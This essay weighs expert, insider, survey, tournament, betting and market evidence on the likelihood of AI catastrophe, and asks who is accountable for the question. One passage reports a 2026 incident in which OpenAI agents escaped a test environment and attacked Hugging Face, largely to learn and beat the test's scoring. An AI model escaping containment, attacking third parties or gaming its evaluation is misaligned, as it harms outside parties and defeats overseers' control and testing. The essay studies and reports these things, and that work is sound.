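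A test that is easy to run depends the least on anyone's ability of these kinds of support. Private agreement from insiders depends entirely on their ability, so it is useful when they know the truth but can't say it publicly, and nearly useless when they don't know it.

### Why the experts are weak

Experts who are right only 60% of the time may be lazy, under pressure or facing a question that nobody can answer well. An outsider who knows only that figure can't tell how much better she might do.

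Suppose some slopes in a valley slide every spring. The council pays its geologists the same whatever they say, so they repeat last year's warnings and are right 60% of the time. A villager has spent 20 years recording how much it rained and which slopes slid. She could well have learned to be right 80% of the time, which would give her predictions odds of 4 to 1. If she thinks a slope will slide and the geologists say it won't, she can reasonably put the chance of a slide at 73%.

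In the next valley, no slope has slid in living memory. The geologists work hard, but they have never seen their methods succeed or fail there, and they too are right only 60% of the time. A villager there has kept equally careful notes on rainfall for 20 years, but with no slides to record, she has had no chance to learn which weather is dangerous, so her reasons may be worth only 1.2 to 1. If she disagrees with the geologists in the same way, she should be about 44% confident in her own view.

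A missing reward can therefore make the experts less reliable without making the outsider less reliable. The villager in the first valley isn't rewarded for accuracy either, but she is curious, the results are there for anyone to learn from, and she has nothing to lose by contradicting the council. Other outsiders do have something to lose or gain. A man who has become famous for attacking the geologists will find it as hard as they would to admit that the other side was right.

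Without feedback, the geologists in the second valley can't learn from their mistakes, and the villager can't learn from hers or theirs. She can't show a good record, and she can't soon test whether she is right. She might still have an argument that others can check, or a theory that people have tested on slopes elsewhere, but the geologists can use those too. The license premise is weakest here, although the experts' consensus may deserve no more weight than in the first valley.

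If she lives under the slope, she still has to decide whether to stay. A 44% chance of a slide is enough reason to leave, and she can leave without claiming to know better than the geologists.

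## Who answers for AI catastrophe, and what they are rewarded for

The geologists in the second valley at least had the job of watching the slope. Hardly anyone had a comparable job for AI when Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote *AI Timelines* in 2021. He estimated that AI had a more than 10% chance of becoming powerful enough by 2036 to bring about a completely different kind of future, and about a 50% chance by 2060. But he said his claims were about topics that "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them."

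No job or credential identified someone as an expert, since the questions drew on neuroscience, economic history and philosophy as well as computer science. AI researchers knew part of the answer, but Karnofsky thought they weren't thinking very hard about the questions. He wrote that relying on them alone would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

Open Philanthropy wrote many of the missing studies itself and asked outside experts to review them. Karnofsky reported that the reviewers disagreed with some points but never showed that a study contradicted a clear expert consensus. This is only mildly reassuring, because questions that no field studies seldom have an expert consensus to contradict.

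His description is now out of date. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues consider what might happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. The group includes senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, university scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at centres that study AI policy full-time.

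### Who owns which question

A field can study a question without anyone being responsible for answering it. Different bodies have taken on different questions about AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting loss of human control caused by AI systems.

| Body | Question it answers | Who pays | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | What can the most powerful models do, and do the safeguards on them work? | British taxpayers | Ministers and Parliament can demand an explanation |
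| International AI Safety Report | What does research show about the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them? | Governments | The next edition can correct it |
| METR | What can AI agents do, and how did they behave in a particular case? | Mostly donors | It loses credibility, and perhaps access to models |
| Company safety teams | Is this model safe enough to train and release? | The company | The company may lose sales or face lawsuits, and the public bears the rest |
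| Outside auditors | Did the company do what it promised? | Usually the company | It depends on the law and the contract |

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science department, comes closest to being responsible for the general question. It tests the most powerful models before companies release them, according to the Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. On 29 November its directors warned the prime minister in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found "no reliable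 evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as the Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Here named officials gave an answer to the head of government, who can ask them about it again in a year. That is most of what ownership requires. But the conclusion Burnham read out has no probability or date, so if nothing terrible has happened by 2035, the directors can still say that capabilities *could* have outrun control.

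The Institute also has to rely on persuasion. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent testing. The Institute will publish proposals for international standards, which governments will then discuss. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, Britain is also spending £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit will therefore be responsible for handling smaller accidents before anyone is responsible for the largest one.

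The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the research, including where the evidence is thin, for officials who couldn't read it all. Governments set up the project after a summit in Britain in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. None of its writers has to decide whether a company should release a model.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, answers narrower questions. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation, as Smartmania notes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and outwit it. Investigators who need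 an invitation can report honestly on what they see, but the company decides what they see and whether to invite them again.

Only the companies can examine a model before anyone outside knows it exists, and only they can decide not to build the next one. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists one from February 2026 and a redacted one from August. The redactions may be justified, since some details could help attackers, but they prevent outsiders from checking all of the reasoning. At the end of November, Polish Express reported in *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI* that Anthropic was delaying its next model for safety checks. If so, its safety staff have some influence on the company's decisions.

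Most outside auditing has yet to begin. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump that covers external auditors, according to the Associated Press. The Pulse of NH reports in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* that Trump called it a "constitution" by which the companies would police themselves. Even a strict auditor may confirm that a company followed its safety plan without learning whether the plan would work.

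Experts disagree about many AI risks but agree fairly well on who should deal with them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts answered three rounds of questions about 24 risks in late 2025. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But developers can wait for regulators to set standards while regulators wait for developers to say what is possible.

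As of December 2026, a company answers for releasing a model, the Institute answers for its tests and advice, and METR answers for its account of an incident. Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities of disaster, but nobody with power over the outcome has the job of estimating the overall likelihood of AI catastrophe and defending that estimate. Premise 3 is close to true of this general question, but less true of narrower ones, where mistakes can be exposed within months.

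### What AI researchers say

An outsider who finds no one who answers for AI catastrophe might ask many people who know the technology. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done this four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio explains in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

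One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% from the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. These figures include futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control, so they aren't estimates of extinction alone.

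Nine out of ten people didn't answer the survey. If those who worry were more likely to reply, it exaggerates how many researchers worry. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%, so a quarter of the field would still see a considerable danger.

A small, self-selected group can give a much more misleading answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

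The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents to AI Impacts expected that by 2042 machines would probably be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the median date was 2098. The definitions differ a little, but hardly enough to account for 56 years, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years from earlier data. Many respondents probably had no settled view and made up a reasonable-sounding figure on the spot.

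A survey at University College London supports this suspicion. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that her team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns and found a very different picture from the one in the headlines. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since someone can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about a more immediate problem. But someone who seriously believed that humanity had a 10% chance of losing everything would surely be inclined to mention it.

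Respondents to the AI Impacts survey showed the same order of concern. Over the next thirty years, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. They also disagreed about the pace of development. About a third would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, another third if it developed more slowly, and most of the rest if it kept its current pace.

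AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at academic conferences. The survey may therefore miss researchers who have seen the newest models. Its answers also predate the events of 2026. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, chance alone could move the first figure by about nine points either way, and "a major risk" could mean many different things.

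### Whether the respondents own the question

Most people who answer these surveys don't work on AI catastrophe. They work on other problems, such as making image recognition faster. They spend a few minutes on the extinction question, and nobody will ask them in 2040 to explain their answers. Like the university engineers who publish on ageing steel but haven't inspected the bridge, they have opinions worth hearing but haven't studied this particular risk closely.

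In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested how well AI experts know AI safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at one large conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, and about one in ten worked on safety.

| Concept | Respondents who had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values reliably) | 33% |
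| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (systems with different goals seeking the same means, such as survival) | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a standard idea in machine learning) | 43% |

Some of this ignorance is less serious than it looks, because people can evidently accept an idea without knowing the research on it. More than 40% of Field's respondents had at most heard of a standard idea in their own subject, yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to instrumental convergence.

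Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool, thought people could always switch it off, and considered the catastrophic risks overstated. Others expected it to act more like an agent with drives of its own. Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more often in the second group. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

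Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not having read the research. His figures are consistent with this but don't show it. The strongest correlation he reports between familiarity and these beliefs is −0.30, so differences in familiarity are associated with only about 9% of the variation in that belief. It is also unclear which causes which. People mostly meet the term "instrumental convergence" in the writing of those who already think AI is dangerous, and someone who finds such writing silly will stop reading before learning the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the same fellowship programme as Field, and they would know the terms and also worry about the danger.

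Field's respondents also read a short passage, either a warning about AI or an ordinary news story. The warnings changed opinions very little. A five-minute passage may be too short, but if people disagreed mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading one should have had a noticeable effect.

There was more agreement on a vaguer statement. About 77% of respondents said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% said such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because an exaggerated danger can still deserve attention. Those who said researchers should be concerned were saying that someone should take responsibility for the question, not giving an answer to it.

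### What companies, academics and critics gain

AI companies earn money by releasing models, and many of their staff own shares. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from a release that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and its shareholders still expect to profit.

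The company's safety team may have estimated the risk perfectly even if the company goes ahead with a release. The release is therefore a poor guide to what the staff believe, just as the Bank of Japan's policy was a poor guide to its economists' views.

The company has a strong incentive to judge smaller dangers accurately, because a model that leaks customers' passwords will lose it business within weeks. But if a disaster would destroy the company along with everyone else, the company gains nothing by knowing whether the chance is 1% or 10% unless it means to act on the answer.

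Academics gain credit for new results, whether they make AI more capable or safer. A researcher who publishes a probability of extinction may be cited for years, whether or not she was right. Academics who study discrimination or labour rights also have reason to play the danger down, because they compete with people who study extinction for the attention of journalists and ministers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics say that preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from the harms AI does today. They may be right, but they would also benefit if ministers agreed. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the survey's methods look less robust than they are.

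People who warn of catastrophe depend on donors and audiences. Yudkowsky's institute relies on donations from people who share his fears. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and either would find it embarrassing to announce that the chance of catastrophe had fallen to 3%. Organisations that exist to reduce a risk also tend to shrink if people stop believing in it.

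The position of those who predict AI disaster improved greatly in 2026. They had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed renewed attention to their views, according to a Bloomberg article relayed by Insider.gr. They now have a large audience. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In another poll, reported by the Pulse of NH, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction.

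This audience rewards a warning before anyone knows whether it will come true. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will survive to give him credit, and if he is wrong, he can say for many years that the disaster is still coming or that people avoided it by listening. The reward for saying that AI is safe has the same fault, since each year without a disaster makes the speaker look wise, and if a disaster proves him wrong, there may be nobody left to hold him responsible.

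Even the AI Security Institute has something to gain from alarm, because a government that fears AI will give it more money. techUK, which represents technology companies, calls the extra £120 million a "welcome win" in *Budget Bytes*. But the Institute also has reasons to be reassuring, because it needs companies to let it test their models and it works for a government that wants AI to make the country richer. An outsider who knows about all these pressures still can't tell which is strongest.

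### Warnings from company staff

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

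Others went further, though not always on the same question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects their estimates:

- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit in the statement it cites.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

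Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

A warning that harms the person who gives it deserves more weight than one that benefits them, as when company experts called a product unsafe. Coxon's warning is the best example here. He gave up a job and probably a good deal of money. He had also built models rather than worked on safety, so his career didn't depend on the danger being real. He may gain some fame, but few people would have predicted that when he wrote his resignation.

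Hubinger's warning hurt him less than it seems to have. He gave it while still employed at Anthropic, and a few days later its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. It is hard to argue that he spoke against his interest when his employer was about to say something similar. The same is true of safety researchers in general. Many took the job because they were already worried, and they would be out of work if the danger vanished. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. He may well be sincere, but he can only have that reason for staying if he thinks there is a risk to reduce.

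Company staff had also warned of the danger in an open letter in July. Signing with colleagues is usually safer than speaking alone, because an employer can't easily punish everyone. But the signatures are also less independent, since some people may have signed after seeing a friend's name.

Staff know some things that outsiders don't, because they have used models that the public hasn't seen and hear what their managers say in private. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon says executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, those executives publicly understate their fear, much as psychologists' doubts were kept out of psychology journals. But we have only Coxon's account of people he doesn't name. He also says that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized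 the civilizational stakes", which doesn't fit very well with his claim about what the people building AI earnestly believe.

His testimony is better evidence of what his colleagues believe than of whether they are right. No one at OpenAI has watched a superhuman system escape human control, any more than the geologists have seen their mountain collapse. An insider may know that a model is better at hacking than the public realises, but he needs the same chain of argument as everyone else to get from that to a 10% or 70% chance of extinction.

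The samples are unusual too. Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned about AI risk, used its own contacts to find 22 current and former staff of the leading AI companies. It filmed interviews with all of them and has released 12. According to Smartmania, Palisade admits that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. We don't know how many people declined because they thought the danger was small and the subject tiresome.

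The figure of 10% also comes up suspiciously often. It is the median in the AI Impacts survey and the lowest figure that Hubinger and Nanda give. Hinton told the BBC that it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. These four figures can't be independent measurements. People tend to say 10% when they think something is unlikely but far from negligible, and by September 2026 people in the field had heard each other use the figure.

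### Marketing and favourable rules

Some people suspect that AI companies spread alarm because they profit from it. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. A company can also use fear to win regulation that it can afford and its rivals can't. A $5 million audit is 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 10% for one with $50 million. Even a general slowdown would benefit a company that is already ahead.

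Coxon anticipated the first suspicion and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The denial is weak evidence, since someone taking part in a stunt would say the same. His conduct is better evidence, because few companies would market themselves by asking an employee to resign and tell the public that the company is behaving irresponsibly. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was more helpful in her interview with Palisade, where she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

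The suspicion is more plausible for executives. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and both run companies with a lead to protect. Irving thinks they exaggerate how much they need each other's cooperation, since either company could stop on its own. If the executives wanted only the benefits of sounding worried, we would expect speeches and voluntary accords but few delays that cost their companies money. If Anthropic is really holding back a finished model for safety checks, that is harder to explain as publicity, though the company may also fear lawsuits or want to fix faults that customers would notice.

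The theory also explains too few of the people who are worried. Hinton and Bengio don't need to sell a model, and a university researcher who ticked 25% on a survey that looked anonymous did not raise OpenAI's share price. In the United States, alarm hasn't won the companies much political favour either. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and says that whoever wins AI wins.

A company can profit from a justified fear, as smoke alarm makers do. If an outsider decides that Amodei's warnings are entirely self-serving, she should ignore them and return to her earlier estimate of the danger. She shouldn't lower that estimate unless she also has reason to think he would have spoken differently had the danger been real.

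## Testing beliefs about AI catastrophe

Even after allowing for everybody's motives, an outsider is left with estimates of the danger that range from a small fraction of 1% to 70%, and she needs some way to tell which are any good. She could check most probabilities against a record, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before they were six. Anyone who doubted him could repeat the calculation from the same records.

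Waiting to see who is right doesn't help much either, because the event can happen at most once. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and another gives 1%. If people are still here in 2100, when both forecasters will probably be dead, that favours the second by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

Paying forecasters for accuracy also fails when the forecast is about human extinction. Under the Brier score, a forecaster does best to report what she believes, but only if someone collects the fine whatever happens, and nobody can collect it if AI kills everyone. Suppose she believes the probability of extinction is *p* and reports *f*. She pays *f*² if people survive and nothing if they don't, so her expected fine is (1 − *p*)*f*². She does best to report zero, even if she thinks extinction is 70% likely. If AI took control and left people alive, someone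 might still score the forecasts, but she couldn't count on being able to spend the money she won.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two co-authors accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". People have tried several substitutes.

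### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that it brought together experts on particular dangers and superforecasters with good records on short-term questions. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and argued with one another in four stages. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and also explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

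The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. A separate question covered catastrophes, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Neither definition includes a future in which billions of people live under the control of machines. The survey of AI researchers did include permanent loss of power, so its 10% isn't directly comparable with the tournament's answers.

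According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The experts' figure was about eight times higher, and months of organized argument hardly narrowed the gap. If each group had treated the other as its equal, as Lewis recommends, both would have ended up near 1.7%.

Each group had a reason to keep its own view. The experts knew more about AI, but people who expect it to be dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions that resolved soon, but nobody had shown that this skill extends to the end of the century.

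By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI systems went on to do | Probability experts had given | Probability superforecasters had given |
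|---|---|---|
| Reach their score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Reach their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Reach their score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four tests all depended on how quickly one kind of AI improved, so they are closer to a single test, which would favour the experts by about 2 or 4 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

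The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Tetlock had found much the same about political experts decades earlier.

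The people who did best on these questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so an outsider can't use the results to pick a side. This is a weak test, though, because 38 questions leave a lot to luck and only some of them were about AI.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress discredit their 0.38% only a little. Suppose a superforecaster reached that figure by giving a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone by 2100, and a 0.76% chance that it would then do so. If recent progress makes her certain of the first part, her estimate doubles to 0.76%, which is still only a quarter of the experts' figure. Most of her disagreement with the experts was about what powerful AI would do, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is very little evidence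 about that.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute has also planned a standing panel of experts who would forecast AI progress repeatedly, so that readers could check the panel's earlier forecasts against events while the same experts were still making new ones. This would provide earlier feedback on forecasts about progress, but not on forecasts about extinction.

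The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could settle some of the disagreement. Some of them gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the others gave it 0.12%. They searched for the questions whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a sensible approach, but the gap is large. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Evidence 50 times more likely would raise her estimate only to about 6%.

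### Paying people to predict one another

If nobody can score a forecast against the outcome, the organizers can score it against other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting what a separate group of capable forecasters will say, which means the organizers can pay them without waiting until 2100 to see the outcome. Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if several teams all expect the others to try hard to be accurate, the most obvious answer for them to converge on is the most accurate one they can find.

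Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that had answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

But the method rewards a forecaster for using information only if she expects the other group to have it too. Suppose she expects the other group to put the risk of extinction at 1%, then finds a good argument that it is really 10%. If her penalty is the squared gap between her forecast and theirs, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that they will find and accept the same argument, her best forecast is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%. If she is sure they will miss it, her best forecast is still 1%.

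The choice of group also matters. A forecaster paid for predicting the superforecasters' estimate in 2022 should have said 0.38%, while one paid for predicting the experts' estimate should have said 3%. Both could have received the top score, even though at least one of those figures must be wrong.

Reciprocal scoring can therefore get people to think hard about a question and bring out what a group already knows, but it can't correct a mistake the whole group shares. The experiment also doesn't show how well it works for questions about extinction, because researchers could only compare it with ordinary scoring on questions whose answers they eventually learned. Forecasters answering those questions have usually seen similar events, so they have some common experience to converge on.

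Tetlock and his co-authors suggest using the same approach to judge which explanations are insightful and which measures would reduce a risk the most. Policymakers would like to know both. A high score would show that someone understands how other forecasters think about these questions, which is useful to people who have to persuade those forecasters.

### Betting on the end of the world

A person who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect on a normal bet, but he can take the money first. Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds the worry fanciful, published the terms of such a bet with Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). He paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The central term, which Caplan gives in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, is that the world hasn't ended if there are still biological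 humans on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky owes the money even if machines have taken over but let some people live there.

Caplan's $100 doubles in real terms over 13 years, if he gets it back. If he could otherwise have earned 2% a year above inflation, he would have had 100 × 1.02¹³, or about $129. With a probability *p* of doom by 2030, he expects 200(1 − *p*) from the bet, so he gains on average if

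200(1 − *p*) > 129,

which means that *p* is less than about 35%. Yudkowsky gains if it is more, assuming he values money in the same way.

This dividing line depends heavily on the 2%. Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year. If Caplan could have earned 5% in shares, he would have had about $189 by 2030, and the bet was worth making only if he put the probability of doom below about 6%. Yudkowsky has in effect taken a loan at 5.5% that he needn't repay if the world ends. If a bank would have lent to him at a lower rate, he should have borrowed from it instead, however sure he was that the world would end.

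The bet shows even less about what the two men believe because the stake is so small that either might risk it to make a point in public. Raising it much above $100 would be hard, because the optimist has to trust the pessimist to pay. Someone who really expects to be dead by 2030 has little reason to set money aside for a payment due that January.

Greg Colbourn, another pessimist, accepted the same terms from Caplan, with $250 now against $500 later. He also took €10,000 from another optimist, who bet that AI won't kill everyone by the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist guesses that the risk of human extinction is about 1 in 10 million a year, while Colbourn puts the chance of doom at about 90% if artificial general intelligence arrives, which he expects within five years. A bet like this shows only whether someone's estimate is above or below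 one probability. It can't distinguish an optimist who thinks the risk is 1 in 10 million from one who thinks it is 5%, because both would gladly take the bet.

People can bet more ordinary sums on something that should happen before a catastrophe. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet between three people who expect AI to transform the economy, including the philosopher William MacAskill, and two who don't, including the economist Benjamin Moll. The first side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year before the end of 2033. It staked $60,000 against the second side's $240,000. Leaving aside what else it could do with the money, the first side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 60,000/300,000, or 20%.

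Both sides will be alive to settle the bet in most of the futures they disagree about, and they have staked enough to make most people think carefully. But they are betting on growth, not catastrophe. AI could make everyone rich without harming anyone, or it could kill everyone before output had risen by 15%. If the growth never comes, people who expected catastrophe soon because they expected very fast progress should become less worried. If it does come, they will have been right about the speed of progress, but whether AI is dangerous will still be in dispute.

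### What interest rates might reveal

Investors bet large sums on the future every day. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates should reflect whether investors expect AI to cause human extinction or rapid economic growth. Someone who expects humanity to die out next year, or expects to be ten times richer, has little reason to save. If many investors expected either outcome, they would lend less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise.

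The economists' basic formula for this is

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate above inflation) and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady spending to being poor now and rich later. Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, so if growth rose from 2% to 30% a year, the real interest rate would rise from 3% to 31%.

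A yearly chance of extinction adds to *ρ*. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years works out to nearly 7% a year, so if investors expected that, ten-year rates should be about seven percentage points higher than otherwise. At the end of 2022, the American government was borrowing at a real rate of 1.6% for both ten and 30 years. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought neither kind of transformation was likely in the next few decades. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

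The argument is much weaker against moderate estimates of the risk. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years would raise interest rates by only about one percentage point, which investors could easily confuse with the effects of an ageing population or government borrowing. The tournament experts' estimate of 3% by 2100 would add about 0.04 points, and rates can move by that much in a day. Low rates are therefore evidence against the view that extinction is both likely and near, but they don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate.

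There is some evidence that people save and plan less when they expect to die sooner. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills in middle age, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people were responding to a clear danger to themselves, whereas a fund manager who has read about the dangers of AI may not change how much he saves. Chow and colleagues also note that economists expect disasters short of extinction to *lower* interest rates, because people save more to protect themselves. AI catastrophe, defined broadly to include mass death and loss of control, could therefore push rates either way.

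### Why a trader may have nothing to gain

Chow and colleagues argue that either markets are right and powerful AI is probably far away, or markets are wrong and there is easily $1 trillion to be made in American government bonds alone by betting that interest rates will rise. Framed this way, the second option looks unlikely, because investors would already have taken such a large profit.

A trader who foresees extinction can profit only if other people come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. Suppose she bets that interest rates will rise, losing £10 if they stay where they are and gaining £50 if they rise soon enough. She gains on average only if the chance of their rising in time is more than one in six. If she is certain that AI will kill everyone in 2035 and that nobody else will worry until the last week, she does better to spend her money than to bet it.

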